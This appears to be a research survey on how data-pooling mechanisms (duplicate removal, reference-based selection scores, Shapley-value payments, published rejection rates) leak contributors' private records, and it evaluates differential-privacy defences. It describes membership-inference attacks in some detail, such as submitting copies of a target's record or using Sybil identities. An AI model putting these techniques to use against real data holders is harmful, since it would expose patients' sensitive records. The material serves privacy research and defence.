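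If the guess is right, every stretch also appears in the patient's form, so the filter cuts it out and leaves A directly followed by B. The model then trains on that unusual pair k times. If the guess is wrong, A and B stay apart. After training, the attacker checks which pair of phrases the model assigns the highest probability. If the filter returned verdicts, the attacker could instead submit the form once for each possible diagnosis and see which version is rejected.

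### Privacy protection that starts too late

DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, limits how much each example can affect a training step and adds noise to the result. Its guarantee starts with the data that reach the training program after the filter has run, so it does not cover what the filter reveals.

Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one CIFAR-10 image. Two datasets that differed only by that image before filtering differed by 256 records afterward. The differential privacy guarantee weakens in proportion to that difference, so a stated ε of 1 could in theory allow as much leakage as an ε of 256.

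The researchers trained 128 models and used the success of their attack to calculate the smallest ε consistent with the results. DP-SGD's own analysis, which is correct but doesn't cover the filter, gave values of 1, 1.5 and 3, while the true values were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. At an ε of 7.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the ceiling on the share of members an attacker can find is above 100%, so it provides no protection.

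Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, calculated how much privacy such filters cost. For duplicate removal, the cost depends on the largest cluster of near-duplicates. In one simple case, where the private step adds Laplace noise to a statistic, the total is

ε(1 + 2m)

where m is the number of records in that cluster. If no record has more than two near-copies, m is 3 and the total is 7ε. With 256 planted copies and their target, it is 515ε.

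The smaller figure holds only if the hospitals can rule out large clusters. Hu and colleagues argue that clusters are usually small in realistic data and that extreme cases are rarely of practical interest. This is reasonable for an analyst with honest data, but an attacker can create an extreme case. Large clusters also occur naturally. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024) cites a 61-word passage that appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text.

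For such cases, Hu and colleagues suggest Propose-Test-Release. The program first estimates, with added noise, how many records would have to change before the data broke the assumed limit. If the number is too small, the program stops. With 256 spokes in the pool, adding the target would create a huge cluster, so the program would almost certainly stop whether or not the target was there. This protects the target, but it also lets one malicious contributor block the training.

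Some filters don't weaken the guarantee. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) score each record using only the record itself and a model trained with differential privacy, then drop the highest scorers. Suppose the filter drops ten records from each of two pools that are identical except that one has an extra record. If the extra record scores low, it stays, and the filtered pools still differ by that record. If it ranks among the top ten, the filter drops it and keeps the record that would otherwise have been tenth, so the filtered pools again differ by one record.

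Modi and colleagues prove that DP-SGD keeps its original guarantee with this filter. Duplicate removal can't work this way because it has to compare records. The proof also covers only the trained model. If the enclave told contributors which records it had dropped, this could still reveal something about other contributors' records, because a record's rank depends on the scores of everyone else's records.

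### Imitating another participant

Defences against poisoning can create the same dependence between contributors. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) studies attackers who join federated learning under several identities. In its example, ten honest participants trained a model to read handwritten digits, and only one had examples of the digit 1. One fake participant with 1s labelled as 7s made the model misread 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two such participants raised this to 96.2%.

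Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, adds up each participant's model updates over time and compares the totals. If two participants' totals point in nearly the same direction, it reduces the influence of both. The researchers assume that honest participants have varied data and that Sybil identities with a common goal send similar updates. The server has to see each participant's updates, but an enclave could process them without showing them to the operator.

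Debenedetti and colleagues used FoolsGold to test whether a particular participant was taking part in training. They trained a face-recognition model with five participants, each holding 90 photographs, 80% of them of one person. The attacker joined in round 20 with 50 different photographs of the target participant's main subject. If the target was taking part, FoolsGold suppressed both the target and the attacker because they were similar, so the model improved on the attacker's photographs only if the target was absent.

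The attacker guessed correctly 85% of the time by comparing the model's error over the 15 rounds before and after joining. Without FoolsGold's effect, an attacker with unusually good information about how the model would behave reached 67.5%. Random guessing would give 50%. This test is much weaker evidence than the duplicate results. It covered only two target people, with ten runs for each, and average accuracy doesn't show how many participants an attacker could identify with very few false alarms.

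Four hospitals that have signed a contract already know who is taking part, so this test would do them little harm. The suppression could hurt them more, because a contributor who imitates hospital A's patient records could make the filter ignore hospital A.

A third defence sorts training images into clusters and uses a cluster's size to decide whether to remove it. Debenedetti's team set the cut-off at 11 images and planted ten copies of each of 50 targets. If a cluster had only ten images, the target was absent. A larger cluster was weaker evidence that the target was present, because an unrelated image could have been grouped with the ten copies, which caused many false positives.

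### Why remove duplicates at all

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates. Duplicates cause memorisation, which exposes people even when nobody has planted anything, and they also weaken differential privacy for the patients they describe. Removing them therefore trades a leak that affects many people for one that a deliberate attacker can aim at a few.

There is strong evidence that removing duplicates reduces memorisation of text. Abadi and colleagues cite research in which removing duplicates from C4 reduced memorisation by up to ten times. *Merlin* (2026) cites a finding that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones, so a filter that ignores near matches to avoid the hub-and-spoke attack would leave much of the problem in place. The benefit also depends on the attack. *AttenMIA* (2026) infers membership from a language model's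 attention, the internal weights it uses to relate words to each other, and found that removing duplicates only slightly reduced the attack's success.

Abadi's team designed a way for participants in federated learning to remove shared records without revealing the rest. In one version, each pair of participants shares a key for encrypting records, and an enclave looks for matching encrypted values. With 50 participants holding about 524,000 records each, this took just over 19 minutes. Removing duplicates cut training time by up to 28%. Records without a match stay secret, but a participant can learn which of its records others hold and who holds them. The security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol, but the protocol doesn't stop a participant from adding a neighbour's record to its own list.

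Later systems still reveal matches. *FedRW* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives repeated records less weight instead of deleting them, but participants still learn which records they share and how often each occurs. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets participants join or drop out during training. A server compares scrambled tags and tells each participant to train on a record or set it aside. A participant told to set a record aside learns that someone else has already claimed the same record.

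Wang and colleagues assume honest participants and leave malicious ones to other defences. If an attacker is the first to claim a neighbour's record, the server only tells the attacker to train on it. But if the attacker disconnects during training, the server offers the record to anyone else who holds it. When the attacker returns, the server lists the records that others have taken over, including the neighbour's if another hospital has it.

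## Data selection scores that expose the private reference set

A filter can select data by resemblance instead of checking for copies. Suppose hospital A has a small reference set of carefully checked patient records. The enclave scores the other hospitals' submissions by how well they match this set and adds the best matches to the pool. The scores can expose hospital A's reference records, even though those records never enter the pool and the model never trains on them.

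In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for developers who use a small private dataset to choose training examples from a huge public collection. In the hospital design, the submissions correspond to the public collection, and hospital A's reference set corresponds to the private dataset. An attacker could work out which records were in the private dataset from the scores, from the list of chosen examples, and even from a model trained only on public data. Developers often publish the selected datasets, and some also publish the scores.

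### A maximum and an average

The study covers two scoring rules. The first uses a pretrained network φ to turn each image into a list of numbers, then takes the cosine similarity between the submission x and the closest record t in the reference set T:

s(x) = max cos(φ(x), φ(t)), over all t in T

The second, TRAK, estimates how much training on x would help the model with each of the n reference records, and averages the results:

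s(x) = (1/n) Σ Φ(x) · G_t, summed over all t in T

G_t is a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve its performance on record t. Φ(x) describes the change that training on x would cause, adjusted for the rest of the public data. Their product is large when they point the same way.

To see why a maximum exposes individuals more, take a reference set of three records that contribute 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30 to a submission's score:

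| Reference set | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All three records | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Without the first | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Without the second | 0.95 | 0.625 |
| Without the third | 0.95 | 0.675 |

Removing the first record lowers the maximum by 0.55 and the average by 0.20. In a set of 1,000 records, removing the closest one could still lower the maximum by 0.55, but would change the average by less than 0.001.

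The maximum is also easier to interpret than the average. An attacker who holds a copy of the first record can calculate its similarity to the submission and see that it matches the score of 0.95, whereas an average of 0.55 could come from many combinations of similarities. The attacker can also use the maximum to prove that a record is absent. If they have a fourth record with a similarity of 0.97 and the score is only 0.95, that record isn't in the set. But they can't tell from this submission's maximum whether the second and third records are present.

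### What the attacker knows

The public collection was CommonPool, a set of 12.8 million captioned images. Six other datasets served as private reference data: three of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10), one of food, one of satellite photographs (RESISC45) and one of medical microscope images (PatchCamelyon).

Wahdany and colleagues assume the attacker knows the whole public collection, the selection method and a list of candidate records, and must work out which candidates the developer used. The attacker sees the scores, the selection or the model. When attacking the model, the attacker can also add a few examples to the public collection beforehand.

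A contributor at hospital D would have less information. They would see results only for their own submissions (a pool that pays by quality might give them the scores). They also wouldn't have a list of hospital A's patients, and without a full one they could attribute a score to the wrong person. But they could choose what to submit, whereas the study's attacks on scores and selections worked with a fixed collection. Under the maximum rule, they could repeat the duplicate test by submitting a copy of a neighbour's record. If it scores exactly 1, the neighbour is almost certainly in the reference set.

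### From scores to the finished model

Under the maximum rule, the attacker uses the score of each public example to vote on candidates, adding a vote to the candidate whose similarity to the example matches the score and taking one from every candidate with a higher similarity. This attack did as well as a hypothetical attacker who extracts all the information in the scores. Under TRAK, the attacker treats the scores as simultaneous equations whose unknowns are whether each candidate is present, and looks for the best fit. With 1,000 reference records from CIFAR-10, the attacks found 98.4% of members under the maximum rule and 100% under TRAK, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

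An attacker who sees only which examples the developer selected can start by assuming that every candidate is in the reference set and running the selection themselves. The candidate closest to an example loses a vote if only the attacker's run selected that example, and gains one if only the developer's run did. The attacker drops candidates with negative totals and repeats the process, usually about ten times. Under the maximum rule, this recovered every reference record that influenced the scores.

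Select-or-reject decisions revealed so much partly because the attacker saw 12.8 million of them. A hospital that submits 1,000 records would get only 1,000 decisions, and each would be harder to interpret than a score. A copy of the neighbour's record might pass because it resembles another patient's record in the reference set, so the attacker needs a submission that passes only if the neighbour's record is there.

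To attack the finished model, the attacker looks for such examples. For each candidate, the attacker finds an image close to that candidate but far from the others, and adds it to the public collection with an unrelated caption, such as one about ratatouille. The maximum rule ignores captions, so the mismatch doesn't affect selection. If the candidate is in the reference set, the developer is more likely to select the image. A model trained on the image learns to associate similar images with ratatouille, and the attacker queries the model to check for this. Five such examples left a detectable trace even in a training set of a million.

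TRAK gives mislabelled examples low scores, so the attacker keeps the correct label and adds words to it, as in "an image of an airplane and ratatouille".

Under the maximum rule, the attack on the model found up to 21.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, on RESISC45 with 100 reference records. Training a model for every trial was impractical, so Wahdany and colleagues confirmed in separate training runs that the trace was detectable, then counted how often the selection included the planted examples. The 21.4% figure therefore holds only if the attacker can always detect the trace. With small reference sets, TRAK was more vulnerable than the maximum rule.

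Language models can leak in a similar way. *Leaky Students* (2026) studied a training method in which private reference answers guide a "student" model but are not part of its training input. The student's generated text could still reveal which answers had guided it.

Submissions are at risk too, including rejected ones. In *CoLA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect every image that a selection step had considered. When the step kept 40% of the images, an attacker who knew the selection method scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recognising only the kept images would have given at most 0.70, so the attack must have detected some of the rejected ones. If the candidates were people screened for HIV, the fact that someone had been considered would itself be sensitive.

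### Why many records stay hidden

Under the maximum rule, a reference record affects the scores only if it is the closest match for at least one public example. In PatchCamelyon, 98.28% of the records weren't the closest match for any of the 12.8 million public examples, compared with 34.16% in STL-10. Few web images look like tissue under a microscope, so a small number of unusual slides were probably the closest match for almost all of them. The scores contain no direct evidence of records that were never the closest match, so an attacker can often only guess whether those records are present.

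The hospitals couldn't rely on the same protection. Their submissions would be patient records much like those in the reference set, so more of the reference records would be the closest match to some submission. A contributor can also make a particular record the closest match by submitting a copy of it, if that record is in the reference set.

Removing the most exposed records makes most of the others more vulnerable. In a test with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the most vulnerable 5% were the closest match for 31.1% of the public collection. When the researchers removed them, other records became the closest match for those public examples, and more than 80% of the reference records became more vulnerable.

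Averaging over a larger reference set makes each record harder to detect. In a set of n records, each record's effect on the score is proportional to 1/n, while the random variation caused by the other records shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 records to 10,000 therefore makes a record's effect ten times weaker relative to that variation. A hospital with only a few hundred well-checked records gets the least protection, although it has the most reason to look for similar data elsewhere.

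Exact scores weaken this protection further, because an attacker can solve for the individual contributions. TRAK reduced each gradient to 32,768 numbers, so its scores supply up to 32,768 independent equations, which is plenty to identify the members among 1,000 candidates. With more candidates than equations, many different reference sets can produce the same scores, which may be why attacks on TRAK scores did little better than chance on the full datasets. But a large set isn't necessarily safe, since the attack still scored about 0.94 on the scale from 0.5 to 1 in a test that started with 25,000 reference records.

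### Adding noise to the scores

Wahdany and colleagues also built versions of both rules designed to satisfy differential privacy. For the maximum rule, they add random noise to each similarity before taking the largest. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation

σ = (2/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

The 2 is the sensitivity, because similarity ranges from −1 to 1. For TRAK, they cap the length of each gradient and add noise once, to the average gradient. They also tried a third rule that compares each submission with the average vector of all the reference images.

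The table shows the share of members an attacker found from the scores at a 1% false-positive rate, with 1,000 CIFAR-10 reference records and δ = 10⁻⁵. Random guessing would find 1%.

| ε | Closest record | TRAK | Average image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 85.9% | 100% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 5.4% | 33.2% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

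These results look far better than the formal guarantee, which at ε = 10 and 1% false positives sets no useful limit on the share of members an attacker can find. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, calls ε of 1 or less strong protection and ε up to 10 reasonable, but urges developers in that range to test for leaks too. Above 10, it describes the guarantee alone as meaningless.

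Even these weak guarantees don't fully hold. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) explains that the standard proof of the noise formula covers only ε below 1, and proves a minimum amount of noise for larger ε. For the maximum rule at ε = 100, that minimum is a standard deviation of 0.14, but the formula gives 0.097. At ε = 10 the formula falls only slightly short, with a δ of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁵ by Balle and Wang's exact test.

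The noise for the maximum rule also covers only one score. Under basic composition, a contributor who receives 100 scores at ε = 10 has a total ε of 1,000. TRAK's scores all come from the same noisy average, so the enclave can score any number of submissions without using more of the privacy budget.

The protection measured in the table depends on the attack. The researchers fitted their attack to simulations without noise, and that attack used only the most informative public example for each candidate. With 12.8 million scores and 1,000 reference records, each record is the closest match for nearly 13,000 examples on average, so a better attack might combine their scores to cancel some of the noise. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) tested five defences that had no formal guarantee, and none effectively protected the most vulnerable records against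 attacks adapted to the defence.

### Whether noisy scores can still choose good data

Wahdany and colleagues left the effect on data quality to future work, but the noise seems large enough to cause a serious problem for the maximum rule. At ε = 10, its standard deviation is 0.97. The largest of 1,000 noise values is typically about 3.1, while a similarity cannot exceed 1. The score would therefore depend mostly on the noise, making it hard to tell a good submission from a bad one.

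Comparing submissions with the average image needs much less noise, because each reference record affects the average less as the reference set grows. In the test, switching to the average removed most of the leak even without noise. But a record from a patient with a rare disease might closely match one reference record and still be far from the average, so this rule could reject data that the hospitals particularly need.

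The evidence is better for a less detailed kind of selection. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026) used private chest X-rays to weight different public X-ray sources. They chose the weights using 10% of the private training images at ε = 1, then used the rest for the final stage of training, which was also differentially private. With one public collection, the resulting models averaged 0.717 across 14 diagnostic tasks, again on a scale from 0.5 to 1. Choosing the weights without privacy protection gave 0.723, and weighting all sources equally gave about 0.68.

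Chen and colleagues also tested for leaks by planting records. In the worst case, the weights chosen without noise leaked enough to imply an ε of at least 5.6. Adding noise reduced the highest measured value to 0.131. The method works with so little noise because it releases only a small set of weights, not a score for every example. The hospitals could use it to decide how much to rely on each contributor's data, but not to judge individual records.

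## Payment scores that depend on other contributors' data

A platform that pays for data has to decide what each contribution is worth. The usual approach, called data valuation, is to measure how much each contributor's data improve a model and divide the money accordingly. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Mayo Clinic platform where patients submit part of their medical records and companies pay for access. A fair payment to one patient depends on everyone else's records, because a record that helps a small pool a lot may add nothing to a pool that already holds ten like it. A contributor's payment can therefore reveal something about the other contributors.

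### Dividing the credit

One could value a record by training the model with and without it and taking the difference in accuracy. But if two patients supply the same useful record, removing either one changes nothing, so both would be paid nothing. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids this by imagining that the records join the pool one at a time. Each record gets credit for the improvement at the moment it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining:

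φ(z) = (1/N) Σ average[U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)], summed over k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

Here N is the number of records, U(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the group S, and the average covers every group S of k other records. *WaKA* (Mesana, Bénesse and colleagues, 2024) lists the four conditions that the Shapley value satisfies: the scores add up to the total improvement, identical contributions get the same score, useless ones get zero, and scores from two separate tests can be added together. Wang and colleagues note that no other rule satisfies all four.

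The number of groups doubles with every extra record, so exact calculation is usually impossible. Nearest-neighbour models are an exception. To predict a patient's diagnosis, such a model looks up the K most similar records, and U is the share of those K with the right diagnosis. Suppose the enclave tests the model on one validation patient, whose true diagnosis it knows. It sorts the pool from most to least similar and sets mᵢ to 1 if the i-th record has the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. In a pool of at least K records, the scores are

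φ(N) = m(N)/N

φ(i) = φ(i+1) + [(m(i) − m(i+1))/K] · min(K, i)/i

The enclave starts with the least similar record, works inwards, and adds up the results for all validation patients. (A later version of the formula treats an empty pool as a random guess and gives very similar scores.)

Suppose K = 1 and the only validation patient has diabetes. Hospital D has contributed the only record, which is of a diabetic. The model predicts correctly with this record and can't predict anything without it, so the record scores 1. Hospital A then adds a record of a diabetic who is even more similar to the validation patient. The score for hospital D's record is now an average over the two orders in which the records could be added. It gets full credit if added first and none if added second, because the model is then already right. The score therefore drops from 1 to 0.5 although hospital D has changed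 nothing, and the drop reveals hospital A's upload.

An upload doesn't always change another contributor's score. If hospital A's record had been of a healthy patient less similar to the validation patient, hospital D's score would have stayed at 1. The effect also shrinks as the pool grows. With 100 diabetics in the pool, each record scores 0.01, and adding a 101st lowers each score only to about 0.0099.

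### Submitting a copy of the target's record

Wang and colleagues turned this effect into a membership inference attack. The attacker submits a copy of the target's record. If the original is in the pool, the two copies share the credit, so the attacker's copy should score lower than it would otherwise.

To know what counts as low, the attacker first builds 32 stand-in pools from similar data. They calculate the copy's score in each, once with the target included and once without, and fit a normal distribution to each set of scores. When the real score s arrives, they compute

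Λ = p(s | target present) / p(s | target absent)

and guess that the target is present if Λ is large. This requires a copy of the target's record, data from the same population, and enough knowledge of the scoring system, including its validation records, to run it at home.

The researchers tested the attack on nine datasets, each with 200 members and 200 non-members, using eight values of K. They measured success by the area under the curve, which is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Across the 72 combinations of dataset and K, it averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.502, almost exactly chance, to 0.765. Only two combinations exceeded 0.7.

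This attack is far weaker than the attacks on duplicate removal, even though the pools were small, which helps the attacker. The area under the curve also doesn't show whether the attack can identify a few people with near certainty. Wang and colleagues present the attack as a proof of concept and don't claim it is the best possible. The attack uses only one score, but several contributors could compare theirs, or one contributor could submit many records.

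In attacks on nearest-neighbour models themselves, Mesana and colleagues found that a record's risk depended more on how it affected the model's prediction for that same record than on how much it helped the model overall. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most valuable records are the most exposed, or that its low-value records are safe.

### Who sees the score

Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, argue that valuation conflicts with differential privacy, because valuation measures how much one record changes a model and differential privacy requires that no single record change the output much. The seriousness of this conflict depends on who receives the scores.

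If the enclave tells each owner only their own score, the noise only has to hide everyone else's records. The score can depend on the owner's record to any degree, because the owner already knows that record. Protecting privacy is much harder if all the scores are published, because each record then has to be hidden from people who can see its score, and the score measures that record's effect. A large negative score in a public list could suggest that a patient's record is mislabelled or very unusual, even if nobody else's score reveals anything about that patient.

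A method that is safe for private scores may therefore be unsafe for public ones. Vana's pools publish their scores, so they would need the stronger protection. Fu and colleagues know of no efficient way to provide it for a whole list of scores.

### Noise much larger than the scores

Even private scores are hard to protect with ordinary noise. The noise has to match the scores' sensitivity, which can be far larger than a typical score. In the diabetes example, one upload lowered a score by 0.5, but in a pool of 100 diabetics each score is only 0.01.

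For the formula above, Wang and colleagues prove that the sensitivity is 1/(K(K + 1)), or 1/30 when K = 5. Many scores in a pool of 2,000 records are around 1/2,000. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the usual formula for normally distributed noise gives a standard deviation of about 0.145, nearly 300 times the size of those scores. When the researchers added noise this way, the scores identified mislabelled records no better than chance.

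Neural networks have the same problem. Fu and colleagues estimated Shapley values for a small network that reads handwritten digits, then changed one training label and estimated them again. With four of the five estimation methods, the largest change in any score was between one and five times the average score. With the crudest method, it was more than 100 times the average. Part of the change may be sampling error, since all five methods rely on random groups of records. Limiting how much credit a record can get from any one group doesn't solve the problem, because each of the other records belongs to half of all the groups and can affect many of the terms in the average.

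An earlier proposal, *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation* (Watson, Andreeva and colleagues, 2022), adds noise directly to the Shapley values. Its privacy guarantee assumes that a single record can have only a limited effect on the trained model. Wang and colleagues say nobody can verify this assumption for neural networks, and Fu and colleagues say the method's estimates are only about as accurate as those of the crudest sampling method.

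Averaging more estimates can make the scores less certain. *Data value estimation on private gradients* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies contributors who don't trust the server and so add noise to their model updates before sending them. Each score averages k evaluations, and each evaluation needs a new update from every contributor. To keep the total ε fixed, the variance of the noise in each update has to grow in proportion to k. For two common types of model, Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance in measured performance then grows at least as fast as k². Averaging k results removes only one factor of k, so the final estimate still gets less certain as k rises. Their solution is to reuse earlier noisy updates in later ones, which stops the uncertainty from growing in proportion to k.

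### Three noisy counts

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the model. Instead of using the K nearest records, their version uses every record within a fixed distance τ of the validation patient. Adding a record no longer pushes another one out of the nearest K. To score a record, the enclave needs to know only the record itself, the validation patient and three facts about the rest of the pool:

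1. how many records it contains,
2. how many of them lie within distance τ of the validation patient,
3. how many of those have the right diagnosis.

Adding or removing a record changes each count by at most 1, so the three counts together have a sensitivity of √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3. The enclave adds normally distributed noise to each count, using the formula for the private selection scores with a sensitivity of √3 instead of 2, then rounds the counts and calculates the scores from them. (The theorem in the paper leaves out a factor of √2, although its proof cites the formula with it.)

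At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the noise has a standard deviation of about 7.5. If 400 records lie within the threshold, that changes the count by only about 2%. The noise does much less damage to large counts than to tiny scores. However, each validation patient needs a separate set of counts, and each set uses some of the privacy budget. To use less of the budget, the researchers computed the counts on a random 1% of the records, which strengthens the guarantee because any given sample leaves out most records.

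Changing the model alone doesn't protect anyone. Without noise, the same attack reached an area under the curve of 0.799 against the threshold version, slightly higher than against the original. With noise, the area fell to between 0.43 and 0.58 at ε = 0.5 and between 0.42 and 0.56 at ε = 1, close to what guessing would produce with 400 test records.

The noisy counts also protect against contributors who work together. The enclave adds noise to the counts once and uses the same noisy counts for everyone, subtracting each owner's record before calculating their score. If everyone except one patient compared scores, they would still have only those noisy counts and their own records. Wang and colleagues prove that the patient's protection stays at the same ε and δ no matter how many others collude, a property called joint differential privacy. The same reasoning applies to one attacker who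 submits many records under different names. If the enclave instead added fresh noise to every score, colluding contributors could combine their scores to cancel some of it.

The proof covers one round of scoring. If the enclave recounts with new noise whenever somebody uploads, each recount uses more of the privacy budget. The method also assumes a trusted server, a role the enclave could fill. It doesn't protect the patients in the validation data. If hospital A supplied that data, those patients could be exposed in much the same way as its reference records.

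### Finding wrong labels

To check whether the noisy scores were still useful, Wang and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and tested whether the mislabelled records got lower scores. The table shows the area under the curve for five of them:

| Dataset | Threshold version, no noise | Threshold version, ε = 1 | Threshold version, ε = 0.1 | Original version with noise, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
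| CPU (computer activity) | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 0.957 | 0.949 | 0.924 | 0.497 |
| Creditcard (payment defaults) | 0.662 | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.491 |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.494 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia entries) | 0.981 | 0.657 | 0.652 | 0.500 |

On most datasets, the noise made little difference even at ε = 0.1. Results were much worse on the two text collections, but raising ε from 0.1 to 1 hardly improved them, so noise probably wasn't the main cause. The 1% samples may have been too small, since the sample from DBPedia's 10,000 entries had only about 100 to cover 14 categories.

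The original version can also use random samples, which raised its result on the CPU data to 0.931 at ε = 1. However, it then took about 30 times as long as without sampling and had no protection against collusion. Records with corrupted measurements were harder to find than wrong labels. The threshold version's results for corrupted records ranged from 0.559 to 0.882 at ε = 1.

Finding wrong labels is an easier test for a score than setting fair payments. For any one validation patient, a record within the threshold scores above zero if its diagnosis matches and below zero if it doesn't. Other contributors' data affect only the size of the score. A noisy score can therefore still separate right labels from wrong ones while being a poor guide to the relative value of useful records, which payments depend on.

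Fu and colleagues found a similar difference with another kind of score. TracIn follows a model through its training and adds up how far each record pushes it in a direction that would also help with a validation example. If the model was trained with differential privacy, an owner's score reveals nothing more about other people's records, because it depends only on the protected training history, the owner's record and the validation example. Mislabelled images were almost as easy to find with these scores as without privacy. But when the researchers listed the 100 most helpful training images for each test image, the private and non-private lists had only about half their images in common:

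| ε | Share of the top 100 in common |
|---|---|
| 68 | 52% |
| 7 | 46% |
| 4 | 47% |

The overlap was low even at ε = 68, which offers almost no formal protection, so some of the difference may come from ordinary variation between training runs. That would also be a problem for payments, because a contributor's income would depend partly on chance.

### Paying groups, or paying everyone

Reusing the noisy counts preserves one of the Shapley value's fairness properties, because two contributors with identical records still get identical scores. But the scores no longer add up exactly to the model's improvement, and Wang and colleagues do not settle whether payments with this much randomness are fair.

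Hiding everything a contributor has supplied takes even more noise than hiding one record. Chandra (2026), in *CHRONOS*, designed a marketplace that gives each seller this protection, with a total ε of 4.25, but acknowledges that the released valuations are mostly noise. Chandra proposes paying groups of sellers over several periods, so that some of the noise averages out. Broad trends in who contributes most become visible after about seven periods, but a seller's own payment then depends on how the group divides the money.

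Mesana, Caporossi and Gambs (2025), in *Measuring the Hidden Cost of Data Valuation through Collective Disclosure*, add noise to the records instead of the scores. In their simulation, a union of Yelp reviewers releases noisy versions of their reviews. The buyer can request new versions, average them to reduce the noise, and use Shapley values to choose the most useful reviews. Each version adds ε = 1 to a review's privacy loss. The buyer needed about ten rounds to identify the valuable reviews reliably, which brings the total to ε = 10 for every review, including those the buyer then rejects.

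Mesana and colleagues call this the hidden cost of valuation. Somebody has to collect and assess every record before anyone knows which ones are valuable, so people whose data turn out to be worthless have still given up some privacy. The researchers argue that every member should receive a minimum payment. If the hospitals went further and paid the same amount for every accepted record, the payments would reveal nothing about how one contributor's records compare with another's. But a hospital would then earn as much for a redundant record as for one that improves the model, and could make money by uploading as many acceptable records as possible.

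## Rejection rates and refusals that reveal other people's data

A pool that keeps each contributor's scores and verdicts private may still publish totals. The hospitals would want to know what share of all records the filter rejects, because a high share could mean that the filter is too strict. Suppose the pool reports that the filter rejected 4% of the first 100 records. Hospital A then uploads 50 records, and the next report gives a rate of 12% for all 150. Rejections have risen from 4 to 18, so if the earlier verdicts stand, the filter rejected 14 of hospital A's 50 records. Anyone who knows when hospital A uploaded can work out that its rejection rate is 28%.

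Rounding to whole percentages doesn't hide this. A reported 12% could be anything from 11.5% to 12.5% of 150 records, and 18 is the only whole number in that range. Rounding hides more in a large pool. With 10,000 records, one percentage point is 100 records, twice as many as hospital A uploaded. The subtraction also becomes unreliable if the filter rechecks old records after each upload, because some of the 14 extra rejections could then belong to other hospitals.

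A more detailed report would reveal more. If it listed duplicates separately, the same subtraction would show how many of hospital A's patients already had records in the pool.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes an active version called an intersection attack. The attacker notes a published total, forces one participant offline, and subtracts the next total from the first. If nobody else's data have changed, the difference is the missing participant's value. An attacker who controls the network can also block every honest participant except one and fill the other places with their own submissions. Both attacks work on any system that publishes exact totals.

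One defence is to publish nothing until many registered participants have contributed. This helps less when there are only four hospitals, because any three can subtract their own rejections from the total and find the fourth's. In a public pool, one person could reach the required number using Sybil identities. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh also suggest adding noise to the totals.

### Ranking participants from the joint model

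A pool that publishes no counts can still reveal whose data are poor if people can see how the joint model improves. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) demonstrated this for federated learning in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*. In their setting, participants mask their model updates with random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the updates. The server sees only the combined update, but it knows who took part in each round and can test the model afterwards.

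If every participant always added the same amount to the model's accuracy, the server could solve for each contribution. Suppose hospitals A and B together add 10 points, A and C add 8, and B and C add 6. Then A must contribute 6, B 4 and C 2. Real improvements vary by chance and shrink as training goes on, so Pejó and colleagues use three simple rules instead:

- **The Good:** if a round improves the model more than the previous round did, everyone who took part in it gains a point.
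- **The Bad:** if a round improves the model less than the following round does, everyone who took part in it loses a point.
- **The Ugly:** if a round makes the model worse, everyone who took part in it loses a point.

Here is how the rules would score four hospitals over four rounds:

| Round | Hospitals taking part | Change in accuracy | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | +3 points | None |
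| 2 | C and D | +1 point | None, since a smaller gain is normal |
| 3 | A and C | +2 points | A and C gain 1; C and D lose 1 for round 2 |
| 4 | B and D | −1 point | B and D lose 1 |

Hospital A ends with a score of 1, C with 0, B with −1 and D with −2. Four rounds are far too few to trust this order, but chance should affect all the hospitals about equally, so the scores become more informative with more rounds.

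Pejó and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and on the CIFAR-10 images, using two types of neural network for each. They divided the data at random among 5, 25 or 100 participants and replaced some labels with random ones. The probability of replacing a label fell evenly from 100% for the worst participant to zero for the best. After 100 rounds, they compared the inferred order of participants with the true one using the Spearman coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0, on average, for a random one. The coefficient was positive in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and group size, but it fell as the number of participants grew.

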